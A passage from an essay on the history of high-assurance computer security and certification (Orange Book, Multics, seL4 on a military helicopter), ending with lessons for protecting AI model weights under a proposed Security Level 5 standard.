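One answer is that the need was never very strong. It is easy to write a requirement into a document, but these agencies had little willingness to pay for systems that met it. The need may also have been shrinking. When the Anderson panel complained about the waste of using separate machines, computers were large and expensive. Once they were cheap, an agency could buy one for each classification level and put up with the inconvenience. The end of the Cold War then brought cuts in defence budgets,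 and the Pentagon looked for cheaper commercial products.

The other answer is that the need was real but nobody made the agencies act on it. An official who waives a security requirement gets a newer machine sooner and for less money. If the machine leaks information, the harm may fall on another part of the government, perhaps years later, and perhaps nobody will trace it to the purchase. The official therefore has good reason to grant the waiver even when the government as a whole would do better to pay for the secure system. MacKenzie and Pottinger do not put it in these terms, but the behaviour Bonneau describes is consistent with this explanation.

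This also affects Lipner's claim that government was too small a market. MacKenzie and Pottinger call the US military the world's most important customer for computers since the 1940s, and by the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million of them. It was still a small market for high-assurance systems, partly because most military computers did not need to hold several classifications at once, and partly because agencies that did have the need could buy something else. The government could have made those agencies buy high-assurance systems by refusing waivers. But it could not have extended the requirement to many other computers without forcing mandatory controls on people who had no use for them, and the email experiment suggests they would have taken it badly.

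The email guard built on the LOCK kernel shows that a government agency could want a high-assurance system, and use it for years, without paying for its certificate or a successor. The guard passed email between classified networks and less classified ones. Smith, who worked on it, says that the NSA "gleefully adopted" it because the agency accepted the argument for its assurance. Smith heard that it was still in military command centres around 2007. The developers had expected the NSA, which ran the evaluation programme, to pay for the A1 evaluation, but the agency was not set up to do so. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

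At least a few government customers valued high assurance in a device that did one dangerous job, which is hard to reconcile with Lipner's statement that such customers did not value what the Orange Book required. Demand for such devices can keep a specialist contractor in business, but it gives a company like Digital Equipment no reason to redesign a computer it sells to everyone.

Lipner's case is therefore strongest for commercial customers, who had little use for mandatory controls at any price. The evidence about government buyers is thinner and mixed. The 1987 procurement policy required nothing higher than C2, so manufacturers never had to decide what they would build if the government refused to accept anything below B2.

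## The view that the technology worked and government let it go

At least one Air Force office refused to give up a requirement for high assurance, though it needed a trick to keep it. In the mid-1970s the Strategic Air Command wanted to send new targets to its Minuteman nuclear missiles electronically. Anyone who tampered with the software might be able to redirect a missile. Roger Schell's office wrote the request for proposals for the system, later called SACDIN, and demanded a security kernel and a formal security model. Schell recalled in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012) that contractors protested that nobody could deliver this, and that IBM was among those who objected most strongly. The Air Force withdrew the request and ordered Schell to remove every reference to a security kernel.

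Schell replaced the phrase with another name but kept the definitions and requirements. Officials searched the new text for the forbidden words and found none. The companies had already won their protest and could hardly repeat it, so they bid. IBM won and built a system that Schell thinks would have earned an A1 rating. It was still running in the early 2000s, but a few years later the Air Force was replacing it because it could no longer buy the parts.

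The A1 rating is Schell's own estimate, and he thinks he left before IBM delivered the system. Still, IBM had called the requirement impossible and then accepted a contract to meet it. People who built high-assurance systems tend to see their whole history this way, believing that the engineering was feasible but the government mostly failed to insist on it and sometimes hindered it.

### What the builders thought they had

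Schell is the fullest source for this view, and he has a stake in it. He co-founded Gemini Computers, which sold the A1 system GEMSOS. The company already existed while he was helping to write the Orange Book, and he joined it full time after retiring from the Air Force in 1984. When he gave his interviews, he was running another company that sold high-assurance products. He was also present for many of the decisions he criticises.

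Schell argues that a capable state doesn't have to wait for programmers to make mistakes, because it can plant a hidden way into an operating system before the customer receives it. He calls this subversion, and says only the Orange Book's top division, A, was meant to deal with it. Division B was meant for cases where applications might be malicious but the operating system was not, and division C for cases where the attackers were amateurs. On this view, the 60 evaluations at C2 and B1 did nothing to protect information that a serious adversary wanted. Schell would have preferred the government to pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost of B3, and leave manufacturers to pay for the rest. But the government had no ready way to charge a company for an evaluation, so it paid for all of them.

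The builders could also point to Multics when critics complained that security made computers too slow. Honeywell's engineers estimated that adding mandatory controls to Multics would make every job take four times as long. To change the company's mind, Schell invited a vice-president to watch Paul Karger, a member of his team, break into a Multics machine at MIT. Karger retrieved a user's password. Honeywell's system administrator suggested that the team had found it in the rubbish, and changed a password on the spot. Karger retrieved the new one too. Honeywell agreed to pay half the cost of the controls, and ARPA paid the other half. The secured version ran slightly faster than the standard one because the programmers had cleaned up the code while adding the controls.

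General Motors used these controls to keep engineering data from competitors, and Schell understands that Ford did the same. This counts against Lipner's claim that commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls, although two car companies are a small market. It is also weak evidence about the cost of assurance, because this version of Multics had labels but no kernel.

Blacker, the set of network devices that reached A1 in 1991, is better evidence that a highly assured system could be fast enough. Schell heard that Blacker's contractor had one design for a central component that was fast enough and another that was secure enough, but none that was both. The contractor turned to GEMSOS, which Schell says met both requirements. GEMSOS was his own product, but Blacker did get its A1 rating.

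Even Schell did not think the technology was complete. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, he repeated a list of hard problems he had first published in 2001, including finding hidden functions in hardware and in programming tools, closing timing channels, and proving that code matches its specification. Many of these were already in the Orange Book's section on what might lie beyond A1. Schell blamed the lack of progress on the profession and its sponsors, who had put little money into solving the problems.

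### The 1976 cut and the proof tools

The builders' first complaint against their sponsors is the 1976 loss of funding that ended Project Guardian. Schell blames the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which reviewed the budget every year and kept changing its objection. The office first said that nobody could build a kernel, then that nobody had seen one running, and finally that a secure multilevel system, "even if successful, would not be useful". Officials there considered time-sharing a waste of expensive computers, so they saw no point in making it secure. The Air Force did not want to pay to solve a problem that the Army and Navy also had.

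By then Schell's programme had spent about $9 million in five years, which included the first work on SCOMP. The Anderson panel had asked for $8 million. IBM announced a $40 million security programme in the same period, and Schell told a reporter that, as far as he could see, $39 million of it was for marketing and the rest for travel.

The officials were wrong about time-sharing, which spread anyway. The delay may have done more damage than the loss of money. High-assurance time-sharing systems had a limited time to find customers, and that time had nearly run out when Digital Equipment was testing its VAX kernel in 1989. A kernel-based Multics released in the early 1980s would have faced a different market, but neither Schell's account nor any sales record can show whether enough people would have bought it.

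Steve Walker, who had planned the evaluation centre, complained that it mishandled the tools for formal proof. The centre endorsed three sets of tools, and a developer seeking an A1 rating had to use one of them. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the tools' creators then had to convert them to run on the centre's Multics computer, when most people were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsement also brought the tools under export controls, and some theorem provers came to count as auxiliary military equipment. Walker said the officials "burned up everybody's energy on the conversions" and then restricted who could use the results.

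SCOMP's developers had struggled with the tools, so there was plenty of other work to put that energy into. The government had also paid for much of the tools' development, and they might not have existed without its money.

### Export controls and the NSA

The State Department's export controls covered operating systems at B3 and A1, so a manufacturer that improved its product beyond B2 faced a new obstacle to selling it abroad. Karger and his colleagues on the VAX kernel called the controls "extremely onerous" in 1991 and thought they would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The government imposed the controls because it did not want foreigners to examine the designs and knew that secure computers abroad would make American spying harder.

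Schell emphasizes the second motive, since the NSA was responsible both for protecting American systems and for breaking into foreign ones. He shows that the agency had a reason to discourage high assurance, but cites no case in which it blocked a product for that reason.

He also cites export controls as a major reason Digital Equipment cancelled the VAX kernel. Lipner blamed the small market, and the controls were only part of why the company expected it to be small. Nobody found out how many foreign orders the controls would have stopped.

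The NSA's control of the evaluation centre was another grievance. Schell recalls that when the armed services and agencies first discussed a national centre in the mid-1970s, they firmly agreed only that it should not be at the NSA. The agency kept its own computers isolated and had no urgent need for multilevel systems. The services feared that the NSA would set a standard nobody could meet, and that they would never get the systems they needed.

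Schell says that the centre's leading specialists had left within two years of its merger with the NSA's communications security work, including David Bell, co-author of the Bell–LaPadula model, and Marvin Schaefer, the chief scientist. Before the merger he had struggled to stop companies hiring his young engineers, and a few years after it he saw almost nobody there he would have wanted to hire. Some of the staff would probably have left even without the merger, since by Schell's own account he had tried and failed to get them a proper career path in computer security inside the agency while the centre was still separate.

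Schaefer is more critical of the evaluators. He thought the Orange Book distilled the soundest principles available, but his history of it also covers its "misuse". His complaint about criteria creep is about how the centre treated manufacturers who were trying to comply, a problem that independence from the rest of the NSA would not have fixed.

The most damaging charge is that the NSA competed with the companies it evaluated. Gemini had 30 promising customers for GEMSOS, and Schell says they all declined because the NSA was promising its own multilevel system, under a programme called MISSI. Customers expected the NSA to approve its own product, but Gemini could not guarantee that the agency would approve one built with GEMSOS. According to Schell, neither MISSI nor several later programmes that made similar promises ever delivered a system with verified high assurance. Bell reported that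 Dan Schnackenberg, who worked on Boeing's A1 server, believed MISSI had put all the A1 manufacturers out of business.

If Schell is right, these customers had a real need and the government persuaded them to wait. Thirty customers was a large number for this market, since Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP. But customers who do not want to buy often give a polite excuse, and Schell and Schnackenberg both worked for companies that had lost sales. Thirty customers might have kept Gemini in business but would not have persuaded Digital Equipment to rebuild its main products.

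Schell blames private companies as well. In the late 1990s he advised the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies whose members considered malicious software their worst unsolved problem. The group designed a way to certify electronic transactions using a high-assurance platform. Another supplier then bought the company that was helping with the prototype and declared its contracts void, and the group gave up. Schell could see no obvious reason for the purchase except to stop the project, though that doesn't prove the motive. The story suggests that some commercial buyers wanted high assurance once they could see a use for it.

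### An attack on a helicopter

This evidence concerns why people did not buy the systems. Better evidence that the approach itself works comes from a later programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), run by DARPA, as ARPA is now called. In 2013, professional attackers working under the programme broke into the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and got far enough that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

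*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by some of the programme's researchers, describes the repair. The helicopter has a flight computer, which does the flying, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages equipment such as the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on the Linux operating system. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of rebuilding it, in four steps:

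1. They put the whole program inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, on top of a small kernel called seL4. This step added no security by itself.
2. They split the program into parts that could communicate only through specified channels.
3. They rewrote the software for encryption, ground communication and mission management in a language designed to prevent crashes and common programming errors. They left the camera software on Linux in its own virtual machine, and assumed that attackers could take it over.
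4. They worked out what an attacker who controlled one part could do to the others.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, roughly as many as SCOMP's. Its developers proved that the code matches its specification, which A1 never required. They also proved that, when configured correctly, the kernel prevents one component from reading or changing another's data without permission. The proofs do not cover timing channels.

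In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard while the attackers tried to interfere with it. They had all the code and documentation, and full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. A second attack came from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The worst they could do from the camera's virtual machine was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received.

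This is stronger evidence than a certificate. Professionals who had beaten the original design failed against the new one, despite having more access than most real attackers would get. But the researchers were describing their own work, and they do not report how long the attackers tried. They excluded radio jamming, assumed that the encryption was sound, and linked their proofs to the security of the whole aircraft only informally. The test was also about protecting the flight from interference, so it did not show that the same design would stop a patient spy from copying secrets.

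### Chips in bank cards and passports

Smith found few Common Criteria evaluations at the higher levels, but makers of the security chips in bank cards and passports now routinely seek EAL5 or EAL6. These levels don't require the formal verification in EAL7, but are well above what makers of ordinary operating systems attempt.

Such a chip has a small, fixed job. It might hold a secret key, check a PIN and approve a payment. That job changes little for years, so the evaluation is still useful when the product goes on sale. Makers also sell these chips in very large numbers. A million dollars of development cost spread over ten million chips comes to ten cents each. SCOMP had only a handful of sales over which to spread its costs.

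The buyers' incentives also differ. A bank that issues cards can lose money directly if criminals learn to copy them, and a criminal can take a card home and study it for months. Banks therefore have good reason to demand an independent examination and reject chips that have not passed one, whereas military officials who waived security requirements seldom bore the consequences.

MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that the Orange Book graded features and assurance on a single scale, which left no place for a product with simple functions and strong assurance, such as a card chip. The Common Criteria made room for such products. Schell had argued for the Orange Book's fixed grades. The government may have neglected high assurance, but he and his fellow builders had also defined it in a way that suited hardly anyone outside the military.

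### Only the core

A sceptic can object that a missile network, a helicopter's mission computer and a bank card each do a narrow job that seldom changes. Securing an office full of people who write and run new software is a different problem, and nobody has built an entire computing environment to this standard.

The builders reply that only the code that security depends on needs high assurance. The security kernel was based on this idea, and the HACMS researchers followed it when they left Linux, which probably had flaws, running beside the critical code. Schell told Muehlhauser that researchers should build reference versions of widely needed components, such as file storage and guards between networks, so that others could use them without solving the hard problems again.

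This is a good answer when a small component can enforce the rule that matters. The HACMS researchers acknowledge that their method becomes less useful when security depends on many or very large trusted components, or when the system's structure changes while it is running. Clark Weissman, who designed the security of ADEPT-50 in the 1960s, ran into related problems on a much later project. Weissman and Levin (2011) warn in *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* that combining secure and insecure components in one complex system creates its own difficulties.

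An AI company could apply the builders' answer most easily to the keys that encrypt its model weights, because storing a key and controlling its use is a small, stable job, like the one a bank card does. The weights themselves are harder to protect this way because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and from then on the trusted computing base includes all the hardware and software that can read them.

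## The view that certification measured the wrong things

Lipner blamed a shortage of customers and the builders blamed the government, but neither argument settles whether a higher grade meant a safer system. Other critics think it often did not. They say the security model did not fit the way people worked, evaluators spent too much time on documents, and certified products were as easy to break into as any others. Lipner agrees with much of this and counts mandatory security and its formal models among the "blind alleys" that the Orange Book diverted researchers into.

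### Programs that had to break the rules

The model had trouble even with ordinary jobs such as printing. No single label suits a print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. If it was labeled Top Secret, it could not put an Unclassified memo in the Unclassified queue, and if it was labeled Unclassified, it could not read the Top Secret documents.

Designers made the spooler a trusted subject, exempt from the ban on writing down, rather than build a separate printing path for each classification, which was the sort of duplication multilevel security was meant to avoid. They did much the same for programs that backed up files or connected the machine to a network. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Mitre's researchers encountered the problem while applying the model to their demonstration kernel and concluded that the ban was "overly simple".

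Each of these trusted subjects added to what the developers had to prove. They did not need to prove anything about an ordinary program, because the kernel would stop it from leaking. The kernel no longer stopped the spooler from leaking, so the developers had to show that the spooler would never copy a line from a Top Secret document into an Unclassified queue, even if a hostile program tried to trick it. That is harder than showing that a kernel compares two labels correctly, because it depends on everything the spooler does with the text. In SCOMP, the trusted software outside the kernel was about as long as the kernel itself.

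Email caused more trouble than printing because people wanted to move information between security levels all day. Lipner says the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment showed that an email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable and hard to use securely.

The second finding is more damaging because a military customer might put up with an awkward system that protected secrets, but not one whose awkwardness led people to make mistakes. Lipner gives no count of errors or users, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the rules rather than this particular system's design. The same rules seem to have worked at the Air Force Data Service Center, where information mostly moved upwards, from Secret programmers to Top Secret analysts, which the rules allow.

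### System Z

In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked the Basic Security Theorem, Bell and LaPadula's proof that a system stays secure if it starts secure and every operation keeps it so. McLean described an imaginary System Z that responds to any request by giving every user, program and file the lowest possible label. Nobody can then read a file labelled above their own level or write to one labelled below it, because all the labels are the same. Every state of the system therefore satisfies the rules and the theorem applies, but an uncleared user can now read every file that used to be Top Secret.

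MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether System Z refutes the model, and they do not take a side. One defence of the model is that System Z is not a fair counterexample because it relies on changing labels. Labels stand for real clearances and classifications, and mandatory access control is supposed to prevent users and their programs from changing them. If the designers forbid relabelling, System Z is impossible.

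But the theorem did not include any such condition. Designers also cannot forbid all relabelling, because governments declassify documents and people gain and lose clearances. Somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate, and the theorem gives them no way to tell a sensible declassification from System Z.

McLean's System Z shows that a proof of security is only as good as the definition of security behind it. It does not show that any real kernel leaked, and no competent evaluator would have passed System Z. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a different definition, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. This definition also rules out covert channels. The developers of LOCK were the first to use it on a real system, but critics complained that the stricter definition worsened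 the conflict between security and usefulness.

### Proving the design but not the code

A sound model would still not guarantee that the code followed it. In 1985, Boyer and Moore attacked A1 for letting unrelated teams write the code and the specification. They wrote that nobody should trust a program until someone has shown that the running code implements the verified design. Supporters had argued that design proofs at least produced better documentation, but Boyer and Moore considered this a weak defence.

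Peter Neumann had seen how difficult it was to prove an operating system secure. He and Boyer had both belonged to the group at SRI that began designing the Provably Secure Operating System in 1973. The formal specification ran to 400 pages. After seven years the group had proved some things about the design and a little about the code, and it suggested in its report that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Neumann thought it hopeless to prove everything from the hardware, "or from the ions", up to the applications. He preferred to look for flaws in the design, as the formal work on LOCK successfully did.

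Neumann was thinking of designers who want to find their mistakes and can learn even from a failed proof. A customer who hears that a system has a "verified design" wants to know whether the machine will keep secrets, which depends as much on the code as on the design. Grades are meant for customers, so Boyer and Moore have the better argument about A1 as a certificate. Still, the manual comparison of design and code that A1 required, and the extra code checks on Blacker, narrowed the gap between the two.

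### Arguing over words and writing documents

C2 and B1 required no formal proofs, and evaluators and manufacturers argued instead about the wording of the criteria. In an early surprise, IBM's RACF got a C1 rather than the expected C2. Lipner attributes this to object reuse. Operating systems often mark a deleted file's disk space as free without erasing the contents, so the old data can turn up in a new file. IBM's engineers thought a safeguard would slow the machine too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included one and got its C2 at about the same time.

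If Lipner is right about the reason, RACF is a poor example of pointless bureaucracy, because the requirement was clear, the weakness was real, and a competitor had dealt with it. The decision is more debatable if, as Schaefer says, IBM lost the grade because customers could switch off the audit log, since a customer who wanted the log could have left it on.

The dispute over "named objects" was less useful. C2 required access controls on named objects, and the Orange Book gave files and programs as examples. Most of the evaluators had not joined the discussions behind that wording, and the authors had removed the draft's list of example systems. The evaluators had to decide which objects, if any, a product could leave without access controls. They also had to decide how far the rules on logins and auditing applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up the printouts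 anyway.

A manufacturer might have to change a lot of code depending on how evaluators interpreted terms such as "security relevant", and could not easily predict their interpretations. A 1988 entry in the evaluators' online forum defined that term as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Unusual designs were a particular problem. One manufacturer put all its trusted software on a microcomputer that ran nothing else. A former employee recalled that the evaluators demanded an extra tool to list who had access to what, because they could not follow the product's own method. They also wanted special isolation on a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted user or program could reach it. The employee thought the evaluators made up a new interpretation whenever a product did not work as they expected. The demand for a listing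 tool seems reasonable, though, since an administrator might have found the access rights just as hard to follow.

At C2, the Orange Book required only a guide to the security features, a manual for administrators, records of testing, and a short account of the design. Evaluators demanded more because they could not otherwise understand the products, and manufacturers' own documents were often incomplete or out of date. The evaluators were therefore checking a description of the product written for them. Boyer and Moore objected to a more serious form of this problem in A1.

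### How certified products stood up to attack

This matters mainly because certified products were no harder to break into than others. In the late 1990s a new industry of researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

Lipner cites a talk at a 2008 Common Criteria conference for this but gives no figures. The comparison may be unfair, because popular products attract more attackers and their makers can more easily afford an evaluation. Few commercial products had gone through a high-assurance evaluation, so the finding is weak evidence about A1. But it does cover the kind of certificate most manufacturers obtained, and the US government reached a similar conclusion about operating systems in 2014.

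Payment equipment has had the same problem. *How Certification Systems Fail* reports that researchers regularly find flaws, some of them easy to exploit, in types of equipment that go through certification, including smart cards and cash machines. One reason is that the certificate may cover the wrong part. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, explains that a US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140, covers the hardware but not the software. A device can get the highest grade and still run a program that gives away its keys. (This is a different Anderson from the consultant who led the 1972 panel.)

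Ross Anderson also complains that the security requirements for smart cards emphasised keeping the chip's design secret. Most attackers probed the chip or measured its power use, which did not require knowing the design. This makes the success of high-assurance card chips look less impressive, but it does not show that uncertified chips would have been better.

Even a careful search for flaws may do little to stop a capable state. Anderson illustrates this with an invented product that has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can spend 10,000 hours a year will find about ten. A defender with 100 million hours will find about 100,000, or a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has about a 10 percent chance of having found any particular one of the attacker's bugs, and only one chance in ten billion of having found all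 ten, though the attacker may need only one.

The odds are usually better than this, because real bugs are often related and one change can remove many at once. But the example shows why examining a large product more thoroughly helps so little. Anderson suggests making the system simpler, which leads to mandatory access controls and devices like email guards. He agrees with the builders about much of the engineering and objects mainly to how the certificates worked.

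### When the seller pays the examiner

Under the Orange Book, the NSA examined products for government use at the taxpayer's expense. Its evaluators were slow but worked for the customer. Europe's ITSEC scheme let the manufacturer choose and pay the laboratory, which Anderson calls "a pernicious innovation", and the Common Criteria mostly kept this arrangement. Manufacturers looked for laboratories that would ask fewer questions, charge less or finish sooner. Governments could in theory withdraw a laboratory's licence for cutting corners, but Anderson says this never happened under ITSEC.

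Anderson draws on a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole. In the model, a seller picks a certifier, the certifier examines the product and may demand changes, and customers decide whether to buy. In most cases the seller does best to find one certifier whose approval customers will accept, and to resist making improvements. Competition between certifiers then lowers standards, though it can raise them when the certifier cares more about the customers than the seller does, as with campaign groups that certify products as sustainable.

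Buyers of certified equipment may not want a stricter certifier either. Suppose a thief defeats the security of a certified payment device and a bank's customer loses money. If the customer sues, the bank can argue that it was not negligent because it bought certified equipment and followed normal industry practice. The certificate is useful to the bank even if the device is insecure. Banks have a strong reason to demand secure devices when they bear the losses themselves, but much less reason when a certificate lets them pass the losses on.

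Voluntary certificates can even be a bad sign. Anderson cites a study which found that websites certified by a scheme called Trust-e were more likely than others to try to install malicious software on visitors' computers. The certificate was cheap and easy to get, so dubious sites bought one, while well-known companies didn't bother. By 2017, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had decided that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It withdrew as a sponsor in 2019.

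These incentives explain the later schemes better than they explain the Orange Book, whose evaluators did not depend on the manufacturers for money. Anderson proposes review by people who gain from finding faults. NASA paid contractors a bonus for each bug they found in software for crewed space flight, and Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA competed to find flaws in each other's designs for controlling nuclear weapons.

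### Lessons for AI

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) introduces eight studies of how other fields test risky technologies. In the study on computer security, *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, Stewart Baker writes that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to a solution, but has been "at best a partial success". He expects AI standards to succeed and fail in some of the same ways. He also warns that early choices in a testing scheme reflect their time and are hard to undo. The Orange Book is a good example because it was written for shared military computers just before many customers moved to desktop machines.

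Microsoft contrasts fields such as aviation and medicine, which rely on strict tests before a product is used, with cybersecurity, where testing is more often a way to learn about risks. Amanda Craig Deckard, the company's public policy director, suggests in its podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that software companies may have come to rely on outsiders to report flaws because there was less emphasis on testing before sale. Outside reports are a weak substitute for that testing when the danger is the theft of model weights. A spy agency that finds a flaw will not report it, and fixing the flaw later cannot recover weights the agency has already copied.

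*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) draws on long experience with systems such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods, or fail to explain its claims to the public. The first danger worries them most, given aviation's record. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves or from the hazard analysis behind them. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

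The comparison with aviation suggests that the Orange Book put too much of the extra work at A1 into checking a design against a fixed model and too little into checking whether the model was right. But the comparison has limits. Aircraft makers check their software very thoroughly, which may be why it causes so few accidents. A spy also deliberately looks for coding mistakes that an aircraft might never encounter by chance.

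Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government frameworks for AI safety they examined relied on weak methods, such as having people try to make a model misbehave and then adjusting the model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They recommend assurance cases, in which developers set out each claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two, so that others can challenge them. They also insist that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller.

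SL5 follows this principle by covering a whole organisation, but a wider scope does not solve the problem of incentives. Anderson writes that almost all large security breaches happen at firms certified under ISO 27001, a standard for how organisations manage security. Large firms often hold that certificate, so the pattern doesn't show that certification makes them less secure. Anderson's explanation is that the auditors have to rely on what the firms tell them. An AI company that hired its own SL5 auditor could have the same problem.

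### The case for having examiners at all

Anderson also gives the best reason for having evaluations. When customers cannot judge quality, sellers of bad products can undercut sellers of good ones and drive them out of the market. Even banks struggle to judge security products. When Anderson worked in banking, he attended a committee on security standards where only about four people knew what they were talking about, and one of them was from IBM. Without an independent examination, such customers have only the seller's word. The National Research Council pointed out in 1991 that anyone who calls a system secure is already measuring it against some criteria, written or not.

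The Orange Book at least gave buyers published criteria, and C2 probably helped spread basic controls such as requiring individual logins and letting users decide who can open their files, though Lipner isn't sure it deserves the credit. The RACF evaluation shows how a grade could help buyers, who would have been unlikely to learn from IBM's sales material that a new file might contain someone else's deleted data.

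## The view that AI labs can reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029

The people who think AI companies can reach SL5 expect that the companies will have to do more than they are doing now. In 2024 RAND warned that adequate security would take far more investment than companies then seemed likely to make. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology predicts that without a special effort, AI systems will probably be automating AI research before the labs reach SL5. The institute responded by setting up the task force, which wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

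The option would still be expensive. Nobody can put up a shielded building or design a new chip in six months, so a lab has to start on both before it knows whether it will need them. The first draft of the task force's standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, therefore covers only measures with long lead times. A lab that follows it pays for much of SL5 in advance. Waiting mainly lets its researchers work without the daily restrictions until the lab activates them.

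The task force has attracted people who would have to carry out the plan. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from the leading labs. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though being listed does not imply agreement with it. According to MATS, a research training programme, Lisa Thiergart now runs an organisation that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with labs.

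Thiergart also presented the standard at a July 2026 workshop on data centre security, whose agenda NIST (2026) published. NIST is the US standards agency, formerly the National Bureau of Standards.

### Why a lab might accept isolation

The draft's main use case is a lab that is close to fully automating AI research and is defending against an attacker with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at this stage a lab's best model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the lab sells to customers.

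This matters because the draft cuts the protected model off from the internet. A lab that did this to its best commercial model today would lose the income from it. The loss would be much smaller if the lab's best model worked mostly on its own research, and the lab could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. The argument depends on a forecast about where labs' money will come from. It also leaves each company to decide which models are capable enough to need SL5, so a company that wants to keep selling a model has a reason to set the threshold high.

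The draft supplements SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, by adding SL5's requirements to each entry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline. Using a familiar catalogue should spare the labs some of the trouble that the Orange Book caused by introducing unfamiliar criteria. But many entries leave the company to fill in its own values, and companies and their examiners could argue about those values as they once argued about "named objects".

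### The network and its enclaves

The outer layer of the design is a network with no connection to any outside network. Staff develop, train and use protected models on it. The network may cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every site meets the same rules.

This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas that hold the weights. Any program that needs to read the weights directly has to run in an enclave. This includes programs that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Researchers can work elsewhere on the network, sending code into an enclave and getting results back.

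An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so the machine can detect and reject altered programs. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. The rest of the network has looser rules because Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run their own experiments. Those experiments run in confined machines with few privileges and no direct access to the weights.

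The enclave is similar in concept to the security kernel. If the enclave's boundary holds, a mistake elsewhere on the network cannot expose the weights. But an enclave contains everything needed to train a large model, which is far more than the 10,000 lines of code in SCOMP's kernel, and the draft calls for testing, whereas A1 required proof. A signed program could also still be harmful, because the signature shows only that the company approved it.

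An attacker who controls the machine might be able to send data out by running approved operations in a particular order, even if none of them leaks anything by itself. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could refuse any sequence that nobody had approved, or that the company could merge small operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, either alone or together. They do not yet know whether either defence is practical for ordinary training and research.

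### How long a theft would take

The draft's most distinctive protection is hardware at the edge of each enclave that limits how fast data can leave, whatever the software inside is doing. If the limit is low enough, even a thief who has taken over the whole enclave would need an impractically long time to send the weights out.

The draft gives no number for this limit. Each company is supposed to choose one to suit the size of its model and the attackers it fears, and the right thresholds are among the draft's open questions. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to leave. The table shows the same calculation for other limits, with the amount of ordinary text that could leave each second, assuming six bytes a word.

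| Outbound limit per second | Time to send out 2 terabytes | Words that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 507 years | 20 |
| 100 kilobits | 5 years | 2,000 |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 20,000 |
| 10 megabits | 19 days | 200,000 |
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 20 million |

At 1 megabit a second, the lab could get a novel's worth of text out of the enclave every five seconds or so. A thief would need the entire link for half a year to steal the model, which would leave no room for legitimate results and should attract attention. Using only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

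But 185 days is a thin margin against an attacker prepared to work for years. The thief might also accept a less precise copy of the model, with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of the original 16, which would cut the time to about 46 days. A cautious company would therefore want a limit well below 1 megabit per second, or very good monitoring of the link.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways for a lab to work within a low limit. The lab can delete a model's working notes inside the enclave and send out only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. The protected model can also send out a general plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside write the code. All this assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs. If they are not, Thiergart and colleagues say, the lab must find other protections.

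The designers who slowed covert channels in the 1970s had a harder task. They had to find each channel inside a shared machine and estimate how much it could carry, whereas one limit at the edge of the enclave applies to every program inside, including any the defenders have overlooked. The designers' secrets were also short. A 500-word memo would leak in 24 seconds through a channel carrying a thousand bits a second, and the 2-terabyte model is more than 600 million times larger.

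The limit does not stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, and it cannot protect a short secret such as an encryption key. Under the draft, companies would move weights between enclaves on encrypted disks, so a thief could steal a disk and wait for its key to leak.

### Links between sites

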